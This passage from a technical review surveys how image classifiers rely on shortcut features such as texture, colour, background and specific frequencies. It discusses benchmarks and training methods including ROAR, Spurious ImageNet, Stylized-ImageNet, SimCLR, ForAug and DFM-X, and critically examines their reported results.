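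Blanking out part of an image causes a similar problem, because the network responds to the blank area as well as to the loss of what was underneath. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. When half of a photograph was covered, a ResNet-50 often labelled it "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first.

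The bias also makes tools that depend on removal less reliable. LIME, a common one, blanks out different parts of an image and scores each part by how the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues found that the parts LIME rated most important for the ResNet-50 changed with the colour of the blanks, and that the choices made with two different colours agreed little more than random choices would. When they blanked out the parts that LIME rated most important, the ResNet-50's answers changed about as often as when they blanked out random parts.

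A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it divides the image into squares and handles them as a set, so a researcher can leave some out without putting anything in their place. When squares were left out, a transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues found that training on images with half the squares blacked out greatly reduced the bias, but retraining means that the test examines a different network from the one in question.

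### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to evaluate importance maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the network's answer. (Dominant frequency maps do something similar for the frequencies in an image.) Hooker and colleagues replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, then train five new networks from random weights and measure their accuracy. If a map gives the informative pixels the highest scores, accuracy should fall more than it does when the same number of pixels is removed at random.

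Replacing pixels lowers accuracy much less when networks are trained on the altered images. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% on unaltered ImageNet images. The same network scored 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, while new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

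Three common ways of making importance maps did no better than random removal in this test. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did much better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR consistently gives blurry maps higher scores, so a high score alone does not show that a map is accurate. One plausible reason is that using a blurry map removes whole patches, while a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

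ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the altered images, which may differ from what the old network used. Suppose the old cow classifier relied entirely on grass, and a new one trained on pictures without grass is just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues would count this as redundancy, because another feature carried the same information, and they warn that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. Someone trying to change what a network learns would welcome this result, because it shows that the pictures contain something else to learn. They would still have to test the old network to find out whether it relied on grass, and compare the two networks to find out whether the new one has learned more.

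### Searching for features nobody thought of

All the suppression tests so far require someone to choose what to suppress. Burgert and colleagues' greyscale filter would not have shown that a network recognises hummingbirds by their feeders. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts without a list of candidates. They looked for "harmful spurious features", which make a network predict a class even when the object is missing. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful spurious feature if the network labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

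The method starts from the last layer, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of about two thousand activations. For each class, the researchers apply principal component analysis to these weighted activations across all its training images, to find the directions in which they vary most. Each direction tends to pick out a subset of the images, such as hummingbirds at a feeder. The researchers then start from a plain grey picture and adjust its pixels to increase the network's response along that direction. This adjustment works only with a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because with an ordinary network it would produce meaningless noise.

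A person then looked at ten directions for each class. These were the ones, out of the 128 with the most variation, whose synthetic pictures made the network most confident in the class. The person marked a direction as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images with the strongest response all contained that thing, and heat maps showed the response mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

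To confirm that the features mattered, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Using real photographs avoids the black squares, seams and leftover outlines that can result from editing an object out of an image. Their benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They used AUC, where a perfect score is 1, to measure how well a network's probability for the class separated these photographs from photographs of the class.

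The network used for the search scored 0.630 on average. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has separate classes for some shortcuts, which may help networks tell a feeder from a hummingbird. But the benchmark includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified, so its scores do not measure how often such errors occur in everyday use.

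Neuhaus and colleagues also reduced the reliance without editing any images, by removing the marked directions' positive contribution to the class score. This raised the search network's average from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The correction stops the network from using the feeder as evidence, but does not train it to use any new features of hummingbirds.

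Other methods have a model propose edits and rank them by how much they change the classifier's output. These searches find more candidate features, but someone still has to decide which are shortcuts. Neuhaus and colleagues relied on people to make that judgment, for example to recognize that a feeder is not part of the bird.

### Why the data cannot settle what to remove

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that labelled examples alone are not enough to make this decision. In their example, each image has one of two shapes, one of two colours and one of two labels. The images come in equal numbers from two environments, such as two places or periods, but nobody has recorded which image came from which. In the combined data, shape and colour agree with the label as follows.

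| Agrees with the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two causal models produce exactly these shares. In the first, shape determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments, while colour follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments, while shape agrees with it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The stable feature is shape in the first model and colour in the second. Every test in this section could show whether a network uses shape or colour, but not which causal model is true.

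Lin and colleagues built both versions from handwritten digits, with shape as the stable feature in one and colour in the other. In a third environment, used for testing, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% where shape was stable and 80.1% where colour was. They also tried a method that uses a first network's behaviour to guess the environments, then looks for features that predict equally well in each. It scored 67.2% where shape was stable and 17.8% where colour was. The method worked only when the first network had relied on the shortcut. Anyone who automatically removes whatever a network relies on is also assuming that it is a shortcut.

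Lin and colleagues prove that for any combined data like that in the example, another causal model fits equally well, but some of the original model's unstable features are stable in it. Choosing between the models requires more information. When they gave a training method the environment each image came from, it reached 66.4% in the version with stable shape and 84.7% in the one with stable colour. For the cow classifier, a record of where each photograph was taken could provide this information, provided that grass predicts "cow" better in some places than in others.

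## Altering texture, colour and background by hand

A person can supply the information missing from Lin and colleagues' data by naming the feature to suppress and writing a transformation that alters it. Researchers have done this most often for texture, colour and background. Each of these transformations also changes something besides its target, which affects what the retrained network learns.

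### Repainting the texture

Geirhos and colleagues measured a preference for texture in networks trained on ImageNet, though other researchers dispute what the measurement shows. To counter this preference, they built a training set called Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the photograph's label. In a repainted photograph of a dog, the outline still indicates "dog", but the texture, which comes from the painting, does not.

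The repainting starts with a network that turns an image into feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each position. A map's mean μ and standard deviation σ describe how much of the pattern the image contains, but not where. The method gives each map X of the photograph the mean and standard deviation of the painting's map,

$$\hat X=\sigma_{\text{painting}}\cdot\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_{\text{painting}},$$

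and a second network turns the changed maps back into an image. High and low values stay where they were within each map, so the large outlines survive, while brush strokes replace fur and feathers. The painting's colours come along with its strokes, so the method alters colour as well as texture.

To check how much texture information was left in the stylised images, Geirhos and colleagues used networks that process only small patches. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary images, but for only 10.0% of stylised images, even when trained on them. An unrestricted ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

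Training on the stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. The table shows how the training affected its other abilities. The corruption error summarises performance on 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
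| Ordinary | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

A network trained only on stylised images was 16 points less accurate on ordinary photographs and no more robust on average. It coped better with noise, but its error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 56.6 to 79.0 for changes in brightness. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that blur hurts because paintings contain more fine detail than photographs, so the network learned to depend on sharp edges. Training on both stylised and ordinary images gave the best robustness. Adding a final round of training on ordinary images gave the best accuracy but lost more than half of the gain in robustness. The resulting network was 0.6 points more accurate than the one trained only on ordinary images, but it also had much more training,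 which could account for the difference.

Repainting also destroys texture where it is a core feature, as Burgert and colleagues' results suggest for corn and stone walls.

### Robustness without a preference for shape

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain in robustness to greater use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by increasing the preference for shape in other ways. They turned photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into edge maps, which are white-on-black line drawings with no texture. They also repainted the edge maps in the style of paintings and blended the results in equal parts with the original photographs.

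They trained a ResNet-18 on each kind of altered image, then continued training on altered and ordinary images together. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
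|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.69 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96 |

The network trained with edge maps relied more on shape than the one trained with stylised photographs, yet it was slightly less robust than the ordinary network. The most robust network relied only modestly on shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from training on many styles applied to images that still resemble photographs, and that the reliance on shape is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings. The experiment is small, but they report the same finding with 200 classes and several other network designs.

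A test with shuffled images also showed the preference for shape seen in the cue-conflict test. Images that all the networks had originally classified correctly were cut into a 4 × 4 grid and the pieces shuffled. An ordinary network still classified 67% of them correctly, compared with 38% for networks trained with stylised photographs and 34% for those trained with edge maps. *The Shape of Events* reports almost no such difference, so how much stylised training affects a network's use of the overall outline seems to vary with the network and the data.

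Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that many of the useful features were already present in the ordinary network, in the sense of the previous section, but that the network gave them little weight. They froze all its convolutional weights and retrained only the scale and offset that each normalisation layer applies to the feature maps. After this training on stylised images, the network's shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The same training on blurred images raised its accuracy on them from 43% to 77%.

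Stylised training teaches a network to ignore texture, which is wasteful if texture still helps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, reward the use of both. They repaint one training photograph with the texture of another, such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon, and train the network to predict a mixture of the two labels:

$$y=\gamma\,y_{\text{shape}}+(1-\gamma)\,y_{\text{texture}}.$$

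With γ = 1, texture is only a distraction, as in Stylized-ImageNet. With γ between 0 and 1, a network has to recognise both the chimpanzee and the lemon to reach the lowest loss. Training a ResNet-152 this way raised its accuracy by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 11.1 points on Stylized-ImageNet. It also improved the result on corrupted images by 8.3 points, although Mummadi and colleagues' findings suggest that the variety of styles may explain much of that improvement.

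### Distorting the colour

The best-known case for altering colour comes from contrastive learning, which Tamkin and colleagues also studied. SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, uses random crops as the two versions of each picture that the network has to match. If z_i and z_j are the network's outputs for the two crops, the loss is

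$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,s(z_i,z_k)/\tau}},$$

where s measures how similar two outputs are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other crops in the batch. The loss is low when the network finds a crop's partner more similar than any other crop.

The network can match two crops of the same photograph by their colour histograms, which count the pixels of each colour regardless of position. One crop of a cow in a meadow may show the head and the other a hind leg, but both contain similar proportions of the same green and brown under the same light. Crops from other photographs usually have different proportions. Matching histograms therefore makes the loss small, so further training does little to teach the network what a head and a hind leg have in common.

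SimCLR removes this shortcut by distorting the colours of each crop separately. It randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with 80% probability, and turns the crop grey with 20% probability. The two crops then have different histograms, so the network has to use something else to match them.

Chen and colleagues tested cropping and colour distortion separately and together. They trained a ResNet-50 without labels, then trained a simple classifier on its activations and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Cropping alone gave 33.1%, colour distortion alone 18.8%, and the combination 56.3%. These figures are low partly because the researchers altered only one of the two versions of each image. When they altered both, increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of its standard strength to the full level raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. Like Tamkin and colleagues' results,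 these accuracies measure what a classifier can read from the activations, not which features the network relies on.

When a network was trained with labels, the same increase in strength lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%, perhaps because colour is useful evidence for many labels, such as "lemon", and distorting it removes that evidence. Accuracy would probably fall further on images for which networks rely strongly on colour, such as the medical ones. Large shifts in brightness or contrast can also turn pale and dark areas into pure white and black, which erases any shape or texture in them.

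### Moving the object to another background

To break the link between an object and its surroundings, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and paste them onto other backgrounds. A segmentation model receives the class name and a broader category, such as "sorrel, a type of horse", and proposes up to three masks for the object. An inpainting model then fills the hole that each mask leaves in the photograph. Six classifiers trained on the original images help choose the best mask, using the score

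$$\log \bar P(\text{class}\mid\text{object})+\log\big(1-\bar P(\text{class}\mid\text{background})\big)+2\log\Big(1-\Big|\frac{\text{object size}}{\text{background size}}-0.1\Big|\Big),$$

where P̄ is the average probability the six classifiers give to the correct class. The score favours a cut-out that the classifiers recognise and a background that they do not. For all of ImageNet, this preparation takes just under 30 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

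During training, the method pastes each object at a random position on a random background, varies its size and blurs its edges slightly. Varying position and size as well as background helps because a network that can no longer use one shortcut may start relying on another.

The mask selection can fail when the six classifiers all rely on the shortcut that the method is meant to remove. If they recognise koalas partly by eucalyptus leaves, as the network in Neuhaus and colleagues' search did, a mask that includes the leaves would tend to score higher. The leaves would then move with the koala to every new background and keep predicting its label. The effect may be small, because each image has at most three candidate masks and one of them would have to include the leaves.

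The table compares networks trained with and without the method. The last three columns come from a separate test set, in which objects 84 pixels wide are pasted in the centre of their own background or a random one. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, appears twice because Nauen and colleagues trained it with two sets of standard augmentations. Swin-S is another transformer.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Own background (%) | Random background (%) | Difference (points) |
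|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, moderate augmentation | 79.1 → 81.4 | 56.8 → 66.3 | 31.3 → 47.7 | 25.5 → 18.6 |
| ViT-S, strong augmentation | 80.1 → 80.0 | 62.8 → 62.1 | 37.1 → 41.6 | 25.7 → 20.5 |
| Swin-S | 79.4 → 80.6 | 59.2 → 64.4 | 39.1 → 43.8 | 20.1 → 20.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3 → 78.8 | 65.8 → 68.5 | 44.4 → 48.5 | 21.4 → 20.0 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much a network's reliance on the background changes. With strong augmentation, the ViT-S gained nothing on ImageNet but lost less accuracy when the background changed. The ResNet-50 and Swin-S improved by similar amounts on both kinds of background, so the accuracy gap between the two kinds barely changed. Every network in the table still lost at least 18 points on random backgrounds. Some of that loss may occur because the test set pastes in whole rectangles, which include a margin of the object's old surroundings and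 probably look more out of place on a random background than on the original one.

Nauen and colleagues also tested the effect of position by pasting objects into each cell of a 3 × 3 grid. The ResNet-50's average accuracy in the eight outer cells was 24.0% lower than in the central cell after ordinary training, and 16.4% lower after training with their method. For the ViT-S with strong augmentation, this gap grew slightly, from 18.9% to 19.5%. The test images used the same cutting and pasting as the training images, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with pasted objects. However, the accuracy of a larger transformer, ViT-B, also rose by 16 points on ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs rather than pasted objects.

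Cutting out an object does the most damage when the mask misses part of it. Accuracy fell quickly when Nauen and colleagues shrank the masks, but enlarging them made little difference. Some labels also have no clear object to cut out. For ImageNet's "lakeside" class, the surroundings are the core feature.

### Background colours in CIFAR

Augmentations that were not designed for backgrounds may do little to reduce a classifier's reliance on them. In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma sorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by hand into eight groups, seven for common background colours and one for everything else. A ResNet-18 reached 95.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but for classes such as airplane, bird and deer its accuracy was much lower in the worst group. Accuracy remained uneven after training with Cutout, CutMix and other common augmentations, and after starting from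 ImageNet weights.

Chiu and colleagues measured the unevenness by taking the standard deviation of accuracy across background groups within each class, weighted by group size, and combining the classes. On CIFAR-10 this spread was 2.24 points after ordinary training and 1.91 with either Cutout or CutMix. On CIFAR-100 it was 12.24 after ordinary training, and both augmentations slightly increased it. Chiu and colleagues' own augmentation, FlowAug, randomly changes an image's overall style, using a generative model that separates the style from local content. Its best version lowered the spread on CIFAR-10 to 1.65.

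Much of this spread could be chance, because the groups are small. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If background colour had no effect at all, a network with 95% accuracy would still show a spread of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(8-1)\times 0.95\times 0.05}{1000}}\approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. At the 96.2% that FlowAug reached, the figure would be 1.6 points, close to the one Chiu and colleagues measured. They report a correlation of −0.89 between their measure and accuracy and count this in its favour, but chance alone would produce a negative correlation. A genuine difference between groups would also need interpreting, since a bird may be harder to see against leaves than against the sky even for a network that ignores the background. The study therefore gives some evidence that common augmentations leave a reliance on background colour, but the reliance may be weaker than the worst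 groups suggest.

### Removing a feature or randomising it

Researchers can stop colour from predicting the label in training by removing it, which turns every image grey, or by giving each image random colours. Networks trained in these two ways can behave differently on unaltered test images.

In the first layer of a network, a unit computes a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values, w_R·R + w_G·G + w_B·B. In a grey image the three values are equal, so the sum is (w_R + w_G + w_B) times the brightness, and every training step changes the three weights by the same amount. The differences between the weights therefore stay at their random starting values, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. These differences affect the sum only when the image is coloured, and the later layers have not been trained to handle the result. If the network started from weights learned on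 coloured images, the differences that made it sensitive to colour also remain after retraining on grey images.

Random colours actively teach the network to ignore colour. Suppose shape adds 2 to the correct label's score, and colour adds or subtracts c with equal probability. With the logistic loss, the average is

$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-(2+c)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-(2-c)}\big).$$

This is about 0.36 for c = 2 and smallest, about 0.13, for c = 0. Each training step therefore tends to reduce the network's sensitivity to colour.

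After removing a feature from the training images, a practitioner can alter the test images in the same way so that the two still match. This is easy with greyscale, which always gives the same result for the same image, and it is the safer choice when the classifier should never use colour. It is less attractive when the alteration also destroys core features, because the network then can't use them to classify new images.

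Edge maps remove texture, while stylised photographs randomise it. Mummadi and colleagues trained one network with edge maps and another with stylised photographs, then trained both further on data that included ordinary photographs. After this second stage, the edge-map network still gave 15 texture answers, compared with 2 for the other network. Edge maps also differ so much from photographs that giving them full weight in the second stage reduced accuracy on photographs, so the researchers had to multiply the loss on edge maps by 0.01. They then tried randomising texture inside the network, by replacing the mean and standard deviation of its feature maps with random numbers while it trained on photographs. This raised the edge-map network's shape answers from 155 to 193 out of 400.

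How widely a feature varies also affects accuracy. Nauen and colleagues trained a ViT-S on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy was 69.9% when objects stayed on their own repaired backgrounds, 75.5% with backgrounds from the same class and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. Backgrounds from the same class add variety but still predict the label, so only using backgrounds from any class removes the shortcut. A smaller transformer did equally well with same-class and any-class backgrounds.

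### Mixing altered and original images

Most of the successful methods here also train on some original images, which reduces the mismatch but brings back part of the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut always matches the label in the originals, and the altered images show one of K equally common values at random. If a share p of the images are originals, the shortcut matches the label in a share

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}$$

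of all images. With two classes and half the images altered, that is 75%, so the network still gains from using it. A network may also learn to tell the two kinds of image apart and use texture only when a picture looks like a photograph. Mummadi and colleagues noticed that their networks began to learn texture again when ordinary photographs joined the training set.

Whether an alteration improves accuracy can depend on mixing the altered images with the originals. When Nauen and colleagues trained a ViT-S only on recombined ImageNet images, its accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training. Adding the original images raised its accuracy to 81.2%.

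The order of the images also matters. On Tiny ImageNet, the same design reached 72.9% without originals, 74.9% when the share of originals rose steadily during training, and 73.2% when the share fell. A curved schedule that also ended with mostly originals gave the best result, 75.7%. These are accuracies on ordinary images, where a network can benefit from relying on the background again. The schedule with the highest accuracy may not be the one that best reduces reliance on the shortcut, as the last row of Geirhos and colleagues' results suggests. Anyone choosing a schedule to reduce that reliance should compare the networks on images where the shortcut and the label disagree.

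## Filtering out the frequencies a network depends on

Hand-made alterations work only for features that someone has thought of. Splitting images into waves avoids this limit, because a program can remove the waves one at a time and record which ones the network depends on, whatever they depict.

### Images as sums of waves

Every digital image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes that runs across the whole picture. In one colour channel of an image N pixels wide and high, the value of the pixel at position (p, q) is

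$$x(p,q)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}A(u,v)\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi(up+vq)}{N}+\varphi(u,v)\Big).$$

The pair (u, v) is the wave's frequency, which sets the direction of the stripes and how closely they are packed. The amplitude A is the wave's strength, and the phase φ sets where its stripes fall. The Fourier transform computes the amplitudes and phases from the pixels, and the inverse transform rebuilds the pixels from them. A researcher can therefore remove some frequencies by setting their amplitudes to zero, then rebuild the image from the rest. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies make up the fine detail, so removing the high frequencies blurs the image.

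A few waves taken from a photograph rarely look like anything to a person, because each covers the whole picture instead of following an object, but a classifier can still use their strengths to predict the label. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) compared the average amplitudes of frequencies across the ten ImageNet classes in ImageNet-10. Zebra photographs had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird photographs were weaker than other classes at almost every frequency. Early in training, a ResNet-18 learned these two classes faster than the rest. A convolutional network can detect such differences in frequency without recognising any outline, because it applies the same weights everywhere and combines the responses.

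Wang and colleagues use the term "frequency shortcut" for a small set of frequencies that a network relies on for a particular class. This is a looser sense of "shortcut" than the one used so far, because it includes features that help define the class, such as a zebra's stripes. Relying on stripes alone still causes errors. For example, the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra".

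The frequencies a network depends on need not be low. In four sets of artificial images, the researchers restricted one class to waves from one quarter of the frequency spectrum, using a different quarter in each set. The network learned that class first in all four sets, even when its waves came from the highest quarter.

### Dominant frequency maps

A dominant frequency map records which frequencies a trained network needs for one class. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, compute it from test images of that class:

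1. Remove one frequency from all the images and measure how much worse the network classifies them.
2. If the deterioration exceeds a threshold, put the frequency back. Otherwise leave it out for good.
3. Go on to the next frequency, until each has had its turn. The network's performance on the final images must stay within 30% of its original level.
4. Save the result as a mask M, with a 1 for every frequency that stayed in and a 0 for every other.

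Because removals accumulate, the mask depends on the order in which frequencies are tested. If two frequencies carry the same information, the first one tested is dispensable and the second then becomes essential. In the ImageNet-10 study, Wang and colleagues avoided this by removing each frequency from otherwise intact images, ranking the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and keeping the top 1, 5 or 10%. But this method can leave both frequencies out of the map, because the network can still use one when the other is removed.

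To test whether a map reveals a shortcut, they filter all the test images with it. The true-positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still classifies correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of other images that it assigns to the class. They treat high values of both as the sign of a shortcut. With the top 5% of frequencies for "zebra", the ResNet-18 classified 80% of the zebras correctly and also labelled 12% of the other images "zebra".

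A high false-positive rate can also occur because an image stripped of 95% of its frequencies looks nothing like a training image, and the network may tend to give such images one particular label. Jain and colleagues, for example, got "crossword puzzle" labels when they blacked out squares in images. Filtering with random masks of the same size would help to distinguish between the two causes.

### Training on another class's frequencies

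DFM-X uses the maps to alter training images. In each pass through the data, it picks a fixed share of the images at random and filters each with the map of a different class:

$$\hat x^{\,i}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\mathcal F[x^{\,i}]\odot M^{k}\big],\qquad k\neq i.$$

Here x^i is an image of class i, M^k is the map of class k, 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. An image of a ship filtered with the truck map keeps its label and its own waves, but only at the frequencies that the earlier network used for trucks. It loses the frequencies that identified it as a ship, except where the two maps overlap, so the network has to classify it another way. The truck frequencies also become less specific to trucks, because images of other classes filtered with the truck map contain only those frequencies.

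Wang and colleagues computed the maps from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then trained new networks with half the images filtered. They tested these networks on clean images and on copies with 19 kinds of damage. The table also includes AugMix and AutoAugment, two general-purpose augmentations that combine many image operations. To get the relative error, a network's error on each kind of damage is divided by the ordinary network's, and the resulting percentages are averaged, so lower is better.

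| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on damaged images (%) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.15 | 77.49 | 100 |
| DFM-X | 92.10 | 81.40 | 86.6 |
| AugMix | 93.39 | 83.47 | 76.4 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 91.99 | 84.56 | 77.3 |
| AutoAugment | 93.47 | 82.78 | 75.8 |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 92.72 | 84.37 | 73.2 |

Filtering alone raised accuracy on damaged images by almost four points with no real loss on clean ones, though AugMix gained six points without maps. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy on damaged images but a slightly worse relative error than AugMix alone, because the filter's effect varied by type of damage. Adding it to AugMix reduced the relative error for noise from 62 to 51, but raised it from 86 to 91 for blur, from 75 to 80 for weather effects and from 80 to 83 for digital damage such as compression. With the larger ResNet-34 and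 30% of images filtered, the combination did better, raising accuracy from 83.71% to 86.42% on damaged images and from 92.18% to 93.49% on clean ones.

These results show that training on the filtered images makes a network more robust, especially to noise. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the network learns from a wider range of frequencies, but they did not test the retrained networks on filtered images to check. Filtering also damages an image, so the network may instead have become used to damage. Wang and colleagues explain AugMix's better results that way, and note that some images altered by DFM-X resemble those altered by AugMix. Comparing class maps with random masks would show whether knowing the dominant frequencies makes any difference.

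### New shortcuts in augmented images

The ImageNet-10 study ran the filtered-image test on networks trained with augmentation. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in four ways and computed new maps for each network. The table gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate for three classes, using the top 5% of frequencies.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
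|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.19 |
| AutoAugment | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.06 |
| AugMix | 0.34 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.24 |
| Stylised images | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 |

Training with stylised images, which Geirhos and colleagues designed to suppress texture, removed the zebra and container-ship shortcuts but created one for Siamese cats. When given only the cat frequencies, the network classified 55% of the images from the other nine classes as Siamese cats, up from 4%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shape shortcut. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. The true-positive rates are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they are rough estimates from only 50 test images per class. The false-positive rates are based on more images, and the increase for Siamese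 cats is far too large to be chance.

The researchers then tested the networks on paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of related classes. The ordinary network recognised only 3% of the horses, which share a zebra's shape but lack its stripes. All three augmentations had weakened the zebra shortcut, but none improved recognition of horses. Weakening the shortcut therefore did not make the network use the animal's shape in a way that carried over to horses.

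### Altering the amplitudes during training

A fixed map describes an earlier network, whereas the new one may come to depend on other frequencies as it trains. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, instead choose what to alter by looking at the current network's gradients. They start from an earlier result about linear convolutional networks. If k_j is a filter's response to frequency j, it grows at the rate

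$$\frac{d|k_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|k_j|^2\,|\phi_j|\,(s-a),$$

where c is a constant, φ_j is the strength of frequency j in a pattern that distinguishes the class averages, s is the strength of that pattern in the data, and a is how much of it the network has learned. Filters grow fastest at the dominant frequencies, and growth stops once a reaches s. The other frequencies then get no further push from that pattern. Changing the amplitudes in the training images changes φ, and with it what the network learns.

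Both halves of the method leave the phases unchanged. The usual reason is that phase carries an image's structure while amplitude carries its style and lighting. *FOUND* (2025), a method for object detection, states this explicitly as a hypothesis. It can only be roughly true, since amplitude also records how strong a zebra's stripes are.

The first half, adversarial amplitude uncertainty augmentation, alters a central block of low frequencies of random size. It measures the mean μ and spread σ of the amplitudes in the block, and how much these two values vary between the images in a batch, Σ_μ and Σ_σ. It then replaces the amplitudes with

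$$A'=(\sigma+d_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma)\,\frac{A-\mu}{\sigma}+(\mu+d_\mu\Sigma_\mu).$$

Stylised images are made with the same kind of rescaling, but their new mean and spread come from a painting. This method instead adjusts d_μ and d_σ over five gradient steps to increase the network's loss as much as possible.

This disturbs only low frequencies, so the network could come to rely on high ones instead. The second half, adversarial amplitude dropout, covers the whole spectrum. It computes how sensitive the loss is to each amplitude, scales these sensitivities to between 0 and 1, and uses each as the probability of setting that amplitude to zero. The network trains on the original images and both kinds of altered image, with an extra loss term that encourages it to give the same answer for all versions of an image.

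He and colleagues measured frequency shortcuts with the filtered-image test, averaging the two rates over the ten classes. Their figures for the ordinary network, AugMix and stylised training equal the averages of those in the earlier study. They did not include AutoAugment, so its row below is the average of the rates that Wang and colleagues report.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Average true-positive rate | Average false-positive rate |
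|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.286 | 0.041 |
| AugMix | 0.242 | 0.046 |
| Stylised images | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| AutoAugment | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Low-frequency half only | 0.265 | 0.068 |
| Dropout half only | 0.280 | 0.083 |
| Both halves | 0.212 | 0.030 |

They conclude that either half alone leads to more frequency shortcuts and that the combination suppresses them. The false-positive rates fit that conclusion, but the true-positive rates fell slightly with each half. The averages also depend heavily on a few classes, and "container ship" accounts for nearly half of the ordinary network's false-positive rate. AutoAugment, which does not target frequencies, did much better by this measure than the method built to combat frequency shortcuts. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's robustness is still unexplored.

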